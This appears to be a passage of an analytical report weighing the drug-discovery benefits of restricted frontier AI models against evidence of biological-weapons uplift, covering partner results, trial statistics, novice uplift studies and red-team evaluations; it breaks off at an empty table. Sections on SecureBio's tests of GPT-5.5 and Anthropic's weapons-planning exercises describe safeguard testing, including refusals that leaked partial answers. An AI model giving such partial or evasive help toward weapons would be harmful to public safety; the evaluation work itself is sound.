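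Laboratory testing still took weeks. Suppose a team needs two weeks to design a set of proteins and four weeks to make and test them. If a model cuts the design time to one day, each round takes 29 days instead of 42, which is about 1.4 times as fast.

Anthropic timed a public model, Claude Opus 5, on a chemistry task. It gave the model the raw files that a contract laboratory had produced while checking a compound's identity and purity. Working in parallel, Opus finished the two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes, whereas the laboratory's report had taken four days. Opus calculated the purity as 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

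But most of those four days were waiting time. The laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on processing per spectrum, compared with the 23 minutes Opus spent on one of the same kind. Opus was slower than a person at the task but could start at once, and it also wrote the report. Chemists could get this benefit without trusted access. However, the evidence comes from one sample, and Opus misread a follow-up test before correcting itself.

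### What Anthropic's partners achieved

In October, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) described work with six organisations. The results include both experiments on cells and molecules and savings on documents and planning. 龙 gives the main figures in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*.

| Partner | Work with Claude | Result | Kind of result |
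|---|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Redesigned a genetic component of a cell therapy for solid tumours | Component about 70% shorter, and cells made about 10 times as many receptors | Laboratory |
| Divergence Labs | Designed about 35,000 antibodies for a food-allergy drug in about a month | Screening found 3 that bind the allergy antibody IgE and 20 that strip it from immune cells | Laboratory |
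| BigHat Biosciences | Helped plan tests of about 1,010 variants of drug candidates over 10 weeks | Best variant bound more than 10 times as tightly, and another candidate withstood 18°C more heat | Laboratory |
| Enveda | Checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents and drafted regulatory files | Human review time fell from over 25 hours to under 3 | Paperwork |
| The Column Group | Assessed whether proteins were worth pursuing as drug targets | 45 pairs of targets and diseases assessed | Planning |
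| Bristol Myers Squibb | Analysed trial plans and the chances of success | A first analysis from one prompt instead of several days' work | Planning |

Generate's result is promising because more receptors can help immune cells recognise a tumour, and the cells killed tumour cells more efficiently in the laboratory. The tenfold increase was in the number of receptors, although Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, described it as a boost in "cell activity". This increase is unrelated to the tenfold speed-up Anthropic claimed in June.

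Generate compared its design with the standard component, and three of Divergence's designs beat an existing drug at removing IgE from cells. These comparisons help to judge the molecules, but to judge Claude's contribution, the companies would also have needed a second team working on the same problem without Claude or with a weaker model. BigHat already used AI and an automated laboratory to improve its molecules, so it might have found good variants anyway. Claude's clearest contribution at BigHat came midway through the work, when it reanalysed the raw data with the researchers and they changed what they were measuring.

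Enveda's document test had a better comparison, in which Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and flagged 7 that they had missed. Since Enveda's manufacturing chemists could spend up to 75% of their time on documents, an 89% cut in review time would free many hours for chemistry. Enveda also said Claude drafted one regulatory document in 4 hours, compared with about 3 months for people. This comparison is harder to interpret because people fit such documents around other work and someone still has to check Claude's draft.

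These savings are weak evidence of how much biology safeguards hinder drug research, since a company without special access could probably do most of that work with a public model. The laboratory projects are the ones a safeguard could stop, because redesigning a cell therapy or an antibody is molecular design.

Anthropic also bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on two rare muscular dystrophies in children. Its founder, Cody Tranbarger, had used Claude to coordinate contracts, shipments and experiments with 11 outside laboratories. In less than 18 months, he took one treatment from an idea to tests in mice, with positive early results. Much of Claude's help probably came from public models, since Mythos 5 did not exist for most of that period. His progress is an encouraging example of what one person can do without access to the most restricted biology capabilities, though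 one founder's success does not show how likely others are to succeed.

### Why long projects may show a larger gap

Nearly all these results come from companies that sell the models or the treatments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* noted that Anthropic had reported the August results itself, though outside laboratories did the testing. Independent testing makes it much harder to exaggerate how many proteins bound, but a company can still choose favourable tasks or publish only its successful projects. The commercial incentive is also growing. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* reported that experts saw drug discovery as a potentially lucrative business for Anthropic.

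But Anthropic and OpenAI have reasons to exaggerate what their best models can do, so the small advantages they reported for the restricted models are fairly convincing for the tasks they tested. It is less clear whether those tasks resemble a whole drug project.

Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on research tasks. The gap was much wider than in protein design. An unvetted biologist could not use Fable 5.1 for most biology, though they could use it for astronomy. When biology tasks in the test triggered Fable's safeguards, Opus 5 completed them instead, so Fable might have scored higher without the safeguards.

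Three months earlier, the limit would have caused a smaller loss of performance on this measure. The original Fable 5 scored 24.7%, slightly below Opus 5, a difference within the margin of error. A new restricted model can open a large gap that the next public model partly closes, so one measurement cannot show the loss for the whole of 2026.

Small differences in accuracy also add up over a long project. If one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 90%, and a single mistake ruins a project, the first will finish 36% of twenty-step projects and the second 12%. The gap was still small in the August campaign, which lasted up to 48 hours, but the models had expert instructions, good tools and computer scores to guide them. Someone investigating a poorly understood disease has much less guidance.

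A large drug company may lose little by using a weaker model such as Opus, because its experienced scientists can catch the model's mistakes before they spread. A small team without a protein designer would rely more on the model's judgement and could lose much more. Such teams also tend to find it hardest to meet the requirements for trusted access.

Anthropic could measure the gap between its restricted and public models by randomly assigning similar teams to Mythos, Opus without its biology filter, or the public version of Opus, then counting how many of each team's drug candidates pass tests in cells and animals. In September it announced a protein-design competition with Adaptyv, offering up to $1 million in Claude credits and laboratory tests for more than 5,000 designs. The competition will show what outsiders can do with Claude, but it will not measure the gap unless only some entrants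 get the restricted model.

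## How much faster discovery would bring medicines to patients

A compound that a model designs in a day must still pass the same animal tests, human trials and regulatory review as any other. These stages take up most of the development time, and most candidates fail in them. Faster design will therefore bring patients a medicine only a little sooner, unless the model's candidates also fail less often.

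### How long each stage takes and how often drugs fail

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) combines trial contracts, FDA records and published estimates to describe drug development between 2000 and 2018. Because stages overlap, the table gives the time from the start of one stage to the start of the next. The costs are in 2018 dollars and leave out spending on drugs that fail.

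| Stage | Months until the next stage starts | Cost per drug | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 31.2 | $11.8 million | 68.0% |
| Phase 1 | 16.6 | $7.1 million | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | $21.0 million | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | $89.3 million | 65.5% |
| FDA review | 16.2 (until approval) | $2.6 million | 88.3% |

The times add up to about 9.8 years, 7.2 of them after the first human trial begins. Multiplying the success rates gives a drug entering phase 1 a 12.5% chance of approval. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* uses data from 2014 to 2023 and puts the chance at 6.7%, with 28% of drugs getting through phase 2. The common estimate that one in ten succeeds lies between the 6.7% and 12.5% figures.

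Trials have also become slower. IQVIA, a health-data company that also runs trials for drug makers, reports in *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) that the median time in clinical development reached 10 years in 2025. At that pace, a drug that entered its first trial at the start of Amodei's "compressed" decade would be approved as the decade ended.

Discovery comes before all of this. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that choosing a target and optimising a compound typically take 4 to 5 years. Many projects also end during discovery. *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline* uses success rates of 80%, 75%, 85% and 69% for the four milestones on the way to human trials, which together imply that about 35% of projects get that far.

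These averages hide large differences between diseases. In data from Sertkaya and colleagues, drugs against infections that entered animal and laboratory testing had a 15.5% chance of approval and took about 8.6 years. Cancer drugs had a 4.1% chance and took about 11 years. A few months lost in design are therefore a larger share of development time for an antiviral than for a cancer drug. Antiviral researchers are also among the people most likely to ask a model about dangerous pathogens.

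### What a faster design stage saves

Suppose a drug programme takes 12 years, including 2 years of design work that a model can speed up. A tenfold speed-up, which Anthropic claims for parts of the work, would cut those 2 years to 0.2, saving 1.8 years. A fivefold speed-up from a public model would save 1.6 years. A team that loses access to the better model and uses the public one would therefore finish about 2.4 months later.

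If design takes D years and a model makes it s times as fast, the model saves D × (1 − 1/s) years. The additional savings shrink quickly as s grows. If design takes two years, for example, a model that did it instantly would save only 4.8 months more than one that made it five times as fast.

Published stage lengths give a somewhat longer delay. Discovery takes 4.5 years and clinical development takes 10, so a programme takes 14.5 years, plus any animal safety tests in between. If a model could speed up all of discovery, losing the better model would add 5.4 months.

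| Case | Length of programme | Work the model speeds up | Saved with the better model | Saved with the public model | Cost of losing the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed lengths | 12 years | 2 years | 1.8 years | 1.6 years | 2.4 months |
| Published lengths | At least 14.5 years | 4.5 years | 4.05 years | 3.6 years | 5.4 months |
| Assumed lengths, public model refuses | 12 years | 2 years | 1.8 years | None | 21.6 months |

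The loss is probably smaller than the published lengths imply, because discovery includes laboratory experiments that no language model can make ten times faster. The fivefold figure is an assumption, and the small gap between the models in Anthropic's August protein-design campaign suggests the real difference may be smaller.

In this example, a refusal sets a team back nine times as long as having to use the second-best model. A team whose public model refused would still have specialised software and its own experts, so it would probably lose less than 21.6 months. But for drug research, having a public model that will do the work matters more than having the best one available.

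### AI-designed drugs in human trials

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Whether that changes in 2027 may depend on what counts as "AI-discovered". *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies use the label both for drugs where AI helped find a first promising compound and for drugs where it drove the whole discovery process.

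Rentosertib meets the strictest definition. Insilico Medicine used one AI program to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Discovery took about 18 months, roughly a third of the usual time.

In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients at 21 sites in China took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reported similar rates of side effects in every group, including placebo. Lung capacity, measured as the air a person can force out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III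 Trial*.

That difference is promising in a disease that normally gets worse, but the trial split only 71 patients among four groups, and twelve weeks is short for a disease that develops over years. The phase 3 trial, which Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 7 July, should give a much firmer answer because it compares the drug with placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* reported that the trial's registry entry did not yet list it as recruiting and gave an estimated start date of 30 August.

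Rentosertib entered phase 1 in 2021 and took about five years to reach phase 3, compared with an average of 3.7 years in data from Sertkaya and colleagues. The extra time in the clinic offset at least one of the roughly three years Insilico saved in discovery. If recruitment takes 16 months and the FDA review is of average length, the agency could approve the drug in 2030.

Zasocitinib, a once-daily psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is much closer to approval but has a weaker claim to the label. IntuitionLabs traces it to work that Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger began around 2016, using physics-based simulations to design a molecule against TYK2, an immune protein already validated as a target.

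Takeda compared its pill, zasocitinib, with a placebo and an older pill, apremilast, in two phase 3 trials. One trial enrolled 1,108 people, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*. The drug met all its main goals in both trials. AJMC (2026) reported that 52% to 61% of patients had at least a 90% improvement in their psoriasis score, and that about 25% to 33% had completely clear skin. More than 90% of those who responded still had the benefit at week 60.

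In a separate trial, Takeda tested zasocitinib against Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb drug with the same target. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib and 14% of those on Sotyktu had completely clear skin, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA is giving the drug a priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027, about 11 years after the design work began.

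Other AI-designed drugs have failed. Santoro (2026) notes in the University of Chicago's *ProMarket* that Recursion dropped its leading AI-discovered drug in 2025 when early signs of benefit did not last. *AI in Drug Discovery* adds that Exscientia stopped one programme after a competitor's data suggested limited effectiveness. Development of DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo's drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, ended after phase 1 despite a good safety record, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.

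### Success rates by phase

Most reviews rely on a 2024 analysis from Boston Consulting Group. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished phase 1 by the end of 2023 succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since a rough 95% range for 21 out of 24 is 69% to 96%.

The phase 2 success rate was about 40%, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites a warning from the data firm PitchBook that AI-focused companies had completed just 10 trials, apparently in phase 2. Four successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%. PitchBook saw 40% as an improvement on the current industry average of 29%, while Santoro called it ordinary, but there are too few trials to support either view with confidence.

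IQVIA made a fairer comparison in 2026 by matching AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reported that 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase 1, a substantially higher share than among their peers. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few programmes had finished phase 3 to compare. In most of the AI-enabled programmes, companies used AI to design a molecule, usually against a known target. A smaller share used it to find the target.

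That choice of targets may explain part of the phase 1 advantage. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology, where safety problems are less likely. The industry's history supports the objection. Norstella found that more than 75% of all drugs passed phase 1 in 2006–08, about the same share as in IQVIA's AI group, but the rate later fell below 40%, partly because companies moved into harder diseases.

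The molecules in the 2024 analysis had finished phase 1 before Anthropic or OpenAI released any of the models they now restrict. The drug developers mostly used specialised systems, which drug companies can still use even if Claude or GPT refuses to help. The clinical record is therefore evidence that AI can design safer molecules, but it doesn't measure how much a restricted language model would add.

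### If the better model also picks better targets

Stańczak and Niazi explain why AI has helped in phase 1 but has not clearly helped in phase 2. A well-designed molecule is more likely to pass phase 1 safety tests, but it will still fail in phase 2 if its target does not drive the disease.

Changing one success rate at a time in the figures from Sertkaya and colleagues shows what each kind of improvement could be worth. The phase 1 rate of 85% is close to what AI-discovered molecules achieved in the 2024 analysis, and the phase 2 rate of 50% is hypothetical. The phase 3 rate comes from *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis*, which suggests that flexible trial designs could raise the success rate to 70–80%, for example by recruiting more patients when a drug's effect is smaller than expected.

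| Change | Approvals per 100 drugs entering phase 1 | Spending on phases 1 to 3 per approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | $312 million |
| Safer molecules: phase 1 success rises from 60.2% to 85% | 17.6 | $296 million |
| Better targets: phase 2 success rises from 35.9% to 50% | 17.4 | $268 million |
| Better trials: phase 3 success rises from 65.5% to 75% | 14.3 | $273 million |

Safer molecules or better targets would each give patients about five more medicines for every 100 drugs that enter trials, which is worth far more than getting the original 12 or 13 a few months earlier. Better targets would save more money because fewer ineffective drugs would reach the later trials.

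Failures also cause delays. A drug that fails at the end of phase 2 has typically spent about 44 months in trials. A small company that has to start again with a new target loses that time plus the years of discovery before it. Avoiding one such failure would save about 18 times as much time as the 2.4 months in the worked example. A large company with many drugs in trials would benefit mainly by getting more drugs approved, since it does not wait for one drug to fail before testing the next.

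If a restricted model chose targets this much better than a public one, losing it could seriously harm drug research. So far, there is no clinical evidence that any restricted model does. The Column Group used Claude to assess possible targets, but nobody will know for years whether those assessments were right. Even then, by a standard statistical calculation, showing that phase 2 success had risen from 36% to 50% would take about 190 drugs in each group, while the 2024 analysis had about ten.

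### Trials or biology

Much of the disagreement about AI and drug development is about what slows development down. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a trade publication, argued in May that how companies run their trials had replaced science and technology as the main limit on productivity. Slow recruitment is one reason. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) put the median time to enrol patients at more than 16 months in 2025.

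Companies also lose time between trials, while they analyse results, raise money and plan the next study. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that these gaps had grown by 3 months. That is more than all the time lost by using a weaker model in the worked example.

Anthropic partly agrees. In August it wrote that many aspects of speeding up drug development had more to do with "policy and operational bottlenecks" than with better science. This weakens the argument that its biology filter is delaying cures, though Anthropic has an interest in saying so because it is defending the filter. It also weakens Anthropic's own promise of medical progress, because better models alone cannot increase enrolment in trials or change regulators' rules.

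A public model can still help with some of the operational work, such as the document checks at Anthropic's partner Enveda. Ellis-Taitt (2026) observes in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* that drug companies can act on these gains without waiting for trial results. If a company used a public model to shorten one gap between trials by three months, it would more than recover the 2.4 months it lost in design.

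Santoro blames biology more than logistics. He argues that AI has made the cheap part of drug development cheaper because chemistry has firm rules and plentiful data, but that scientists understand the causes of disease only in fragments. *Timelines of translational science* similarly points to gaps in basic research that limit how many good candidates reach trials at all. On this view, faster trial recruitment would mostly help companies find out sooner that their drugs don't work.

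Santoro is probably right about targets but underrates the early stages. According to Sertkaya and colleagues, work before human trials accounts for only 6.8% of what a company spends on a successful drug. That share rises to 27% with the cost of failed drugs included, and to 40% when the cost of tying up money for years is added. It rises because companies pay for early research on many candidates and wait longest for a return on it.

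Zasocitinib also shows that a drug's molecular design matters, not only its target. Takeda's drug and Sotyktu act on the same protein, yet more than twice as many patients had clear skin on Takeda's. The better molecule evidently made a large difference to patients, and molecular design is one of the fields Anthropic has restricted. But chemists designed zasocitinib with simulation software, years before a language model could have helped.

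History is a reason for caution about any technology that speeds up discovery. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* describes "Eroom's law", the finding that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has halved roughly every nine years since 1950. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* suggests that DNA sequencing, automated screening and computational drug design, which companies adopted to save time and reduce failures, may even have added to costs.

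These technologies gave chemists more candidates but did not help them choose which targets to pursue. Powerful AI could have a different effect if it improves that choice, as Amodei expects. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Jayanth says the 2024 analysis also allowed for this possibility, since many companies were investing in AI to find and validate targets. The two sides of the dispute are compatible, because poor targets increase the number of attempts a company needs and slow trials lengthen each one.

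### What a delay costs

Sertkaya and colleagues measure the cost of development time through the cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere. They assume a return of 11% a year after inflation. A new drug costs $515.8 million to develop, including the cost of failures, and the cost of capital raises this to $879.3 million. Time therefore accounts for about 41% of the total. The total is very uncertain, with a 95% range from $417 million to $1.3 billion.

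At that rate, a delay of 2.4 months before human trials would add at most about $8 million per approved drug, or less than 1% of the total, because the company would have to finance its early spending for longer. That spending is about $353 million, including failures and the cost of capital. If a refusal caused the full 1.8-year delay, the same calculation would give about $77 million.

A delay also postpones a company's sales. pharmaphorum reports that some analysts expect zasocitinib sales to peak at $5 billion a year, so 2.4 months of peak sales would be worth about $1 billion. A delay during a trial can permanently cost the company some of those sales, because the patent term is already running. Companies usually patent a compound after designing it, so a slower design stage would mostly postpone sales.

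None of these sums includes what patients lose. If a drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, delaying it by 2.4 months means about 2,000 more deaths. But a company making design decisions does not know which candidate will succeed. If a candidate has an 8.5% chance of approval, the expected loss from the same delay is about 170 deaths, or about 1,500 if the delay is 1.8 years. Most drugs prevent far fewer than 10,000 deaths a year, and some, like zasocitinib, mainly improve patients' quality of life. Even so, a few months' delay across hundreds of programmes could do considerable harm.

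## Evidence that the models could help someone make a weapon

These delays are worth accepting only if the limits prevent something worse, which depends on how much a model would help a person trying to make a weapon. Nobody can ethically test that directly, so researchers have given beginners harmless laboratory tasks, specialists have tried to get dangerous help from new models, and Anthropic has described how it saw some scientists use Claude. The best evidence on beginners is fairly reassuring, while the evidence on trained scientists is more worrying but much more limited.

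### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether AI helps inexperienced people do real laboratory work. It had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, while earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They switched off the safety classifiers, so a filter could not explain a poor result.

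For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

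Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting a beginner's chances by three quarters to more than doubling them.

The range is so wide because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that there was none.

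The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew the cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

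Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. That makes sense for work like keeping cells free of contamination, which is easier to learn from a video than from written instructions. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, a mistake a beginner is unlikely to notice. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to think less of them, while those without access became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

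The researchers made the work easier than a real attempt would be. They supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did each task separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped pay for the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over it.

### Beginners at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when beginners did everything on a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered difficult biology questions over two months, alternating between having the models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, each under just one of those conditions.

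The paper reports that beginners were 4.16 times as accurate with the models (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | Not tested |
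| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | Not tested |
| Questions on practical virology (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Questions on high-risk human pathogens (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long virology design task (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not tested |

The laboratory figures are the share of people who succeeded, and the others are average scores. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that experts also took, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On many of the tests, the models scored higher alone than beginners did using them. On one molecular biology set, for example, the best model scored 49% alone, while beginners with models scored 25%.

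AI made no clear difference to the long virology task. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper. They suspect that the models help most with finding the right source, and that providing the paper removed this advantage. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others.

The physical work probably explains why the two studies disagree. A beginner can copy a model's answer to a written question, but in a laboratory they have to carry it out correctly for days, notice when something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Hong and colleagues also counted only people who completed all three tasks, so that count left out any help a model gave to someone who failed one. The age of the models cannot explain the disagreement, because both studies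 used models from mid-2025.

The two results are just about statistically compatible. If beginners without AI get 5% of the answers right, the odds range in the computer study means that AI made them about 2.4 to 5.3 times as accurate. The laboratory range is 0.24 to 2.62, which barely overlaps with this. Laboratory work probably removes much of the benefit seen in the computer study, but the laboratory trial had too few successes to measure how much.

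Zhang and colleagues also report that almost 90% of the participants who had models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Companies have since tightened those safeguards considerably, and the models have improved, so both studies describe an earlier generation of AI. Neither study tested trained biologists with a model.

### GPT-5.5 against human experts

In April 2026 SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the BioTIER questions, spent a week testing two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, with OpenAI's biology filter switched off. On four sets of expert-level questions, the model scored between 52% and 65%. It outscored every human expert who had taken them except one, who had answered only two questions on one of the sets.

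One of the four, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers problems that come up in laboratory work and also supplied the virology questions in the beginners' study. Human experts average about 22% on it. Beginners using mid-2025 models scored 28%, and GPT-5.5 scored 52% by itself less than a year later. But Anthropic's three successive Mythos models all scored between 56% and 59%, so the test is no longer much help in judging which new model is more dangerous.

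A high score is still far from an attack, because biological harm also requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* contrasts this with hacking, where a model can find and exploit a weakness entirely on a computer. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous biological ability to emerge gradually, with no clear threshold. Its combined index of biological ability has risen from one generation of models to the next, but it has the same limit as the tests it combines.

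SecureBio's conversations with GPT-5.5 are more informative about skilled users. Three of its scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours questioning the model. When told the samples and aim of an unpublished study, the model proposed experiments that largely matched the ones scientists had done. It also misread a published paper and kept defending its mistake until someone pointed it out.

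GPT-5.5 usually withheld practical instructions but would discuss a research problem in general terms. SecureBio thought this would limit the help a novice could get but might still help an experienced scientist, who already knows the techniques and mainly needs to decide what to try. It also found that some refusals contained part of the answer. It concluded that the main concern was the model helping experts with sophisticated planning.

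The same planning help could save a drug laboratory months. The conversations show that GPT-5.5 has impressive planning skill, but SecureBio did not measure how much better its scientists would plan with the model than without it.

### Anthropic's judgments on Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic training make a known weapon. It concluded that the model did not reach the higher threshold, which covers new weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

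A harmless exercise produced the result that worried the company most. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the teams with a plant-disease specialist. The expert graders guessed that each plan would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

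Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could replace specialist knowledge for some tasks. But every team had Mythos 5, so the exercise cannot show how well the generalists would have done without it. With only six teams, generalists would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five even if all the teams had been equally good. The result is therefore weak evidence that the generalists overtook the specialists, though it is reasonable evidence that the model brought them roughly level.

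Other exercises dealt with weapons directly. Five teams of three used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios and reported moderate to high help with most of the work, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. In a chemical exercise, seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic reported a significant benefit, but ten people are too few to measure one. Even if five of the seven had succeeded at some task and none of the three had, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about one time in twelve.

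Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold because it rarely had new ideas, accepted users' flawed plans and was too optimistic about its own. But the company thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded expert team and "materially increase their chances of success". A model can therefore stay below that threshold and still provide the significant uplift that Anthropic warned about in August.

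In that warning, Anthropic defined significant uplift as abilities that a malicious user could not get elsewhere. The exercises do not establish uplift in that sense, because none of them included a group using another company's model. By then, SecureBio had found that GPT-5.5 outscored human experts. An attacker who lost access to Fable might have switched to another strong model and lost only the difference between the two, as a drug researcher would.

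### The verdict on Mythos 5.1 and its critics

Anthropic reached the same verdict on Opus 5 in July. In September the company repeated the rice exercise with Mythos 5.1, this time with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. The specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. These findings support the cautious reading of the June result. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said they could not have completed the task without the model.

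Experts also rated the model's help with weapons scenarios from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (insights that few specialists in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

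Anthropic listed four weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The model still had few new ideas and poor strategic judgment. It sometimes misreported what published studies had found, and it wrote laboratory plans that ignored practical limits such as available space and staff. A user needed expertise to catch these errors.

Each of these weaknesses would also hold back a drug project, and a model that mostly recombines published work is not yet the "virtual biologist" Amodei forecast. If Anthropic fixes the weaknesses, the model will come closer both to what he forecast and to needing the higher level of protection.

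Outside critics agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls below the threshold, but thought the tests would be too shallow for stronger models. They noted that the verdict depends heavily on a few people's opinions. They also suspected that the model had too little computing time in an automated test of RNA sequence design, where it had two hours of tool use and human contestants had two to three hours. A state weapons programme would not be limited to two hours. When Anthropic allowed 24 hours, more tokens and access to earlier attempts, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, though the earlier attempts may have helped more than the extra time.

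The critics also wanted an outside body to review the evidence, including what Anthropic does not publish. Outsiders helped run and grade the rice exercise, but Anthropic decided what the results meant. Anthropic sells the model, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a conclusion that allows a release. It has so far added safeguards earlier than its own policy required, which makes a deliberately lenient conclusion less likely. It could still make an honest mistake, which an outside reviewer would help to catch.

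Anthropic had already conceded some of this in its safety report. It called the automated tests necessary but not sufficient. It also said that its expert testers had used an early version of the model, whose weaknesses were probably somewhat worse than the finished model's, and that this "modestly" reduced its confidence in the verdict. The finished model may therefore be more capable than the testers' ratings suggest.

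In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic's product page tells customers that models of this class have enough biological knowledge that someone could misuse them to create dangerous weapons. This warning is consistent with the November judgment, because the threshold is high and the company is worried about models well below it.

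This makes the thresholds a poor guide to what the company will do. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that many real decisions now fall between the two, and proposes extra warning levels based on how far a model removes the obstacles to making a weapon. These would also help drug companies, which cannot now tell from Anthropic's policy which result would make it tighten or relax the biology filter.

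### What Anthropic saw scientists doing

Tests measure what a model could do for a hypothetical attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes what five real users or groups did with Claude. Anthropic said it knew of no other private company that had published such evidence. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries.

| Subject | What Anthropic observed | What it inferred | What Claude contributed |
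|---|---|---|---|
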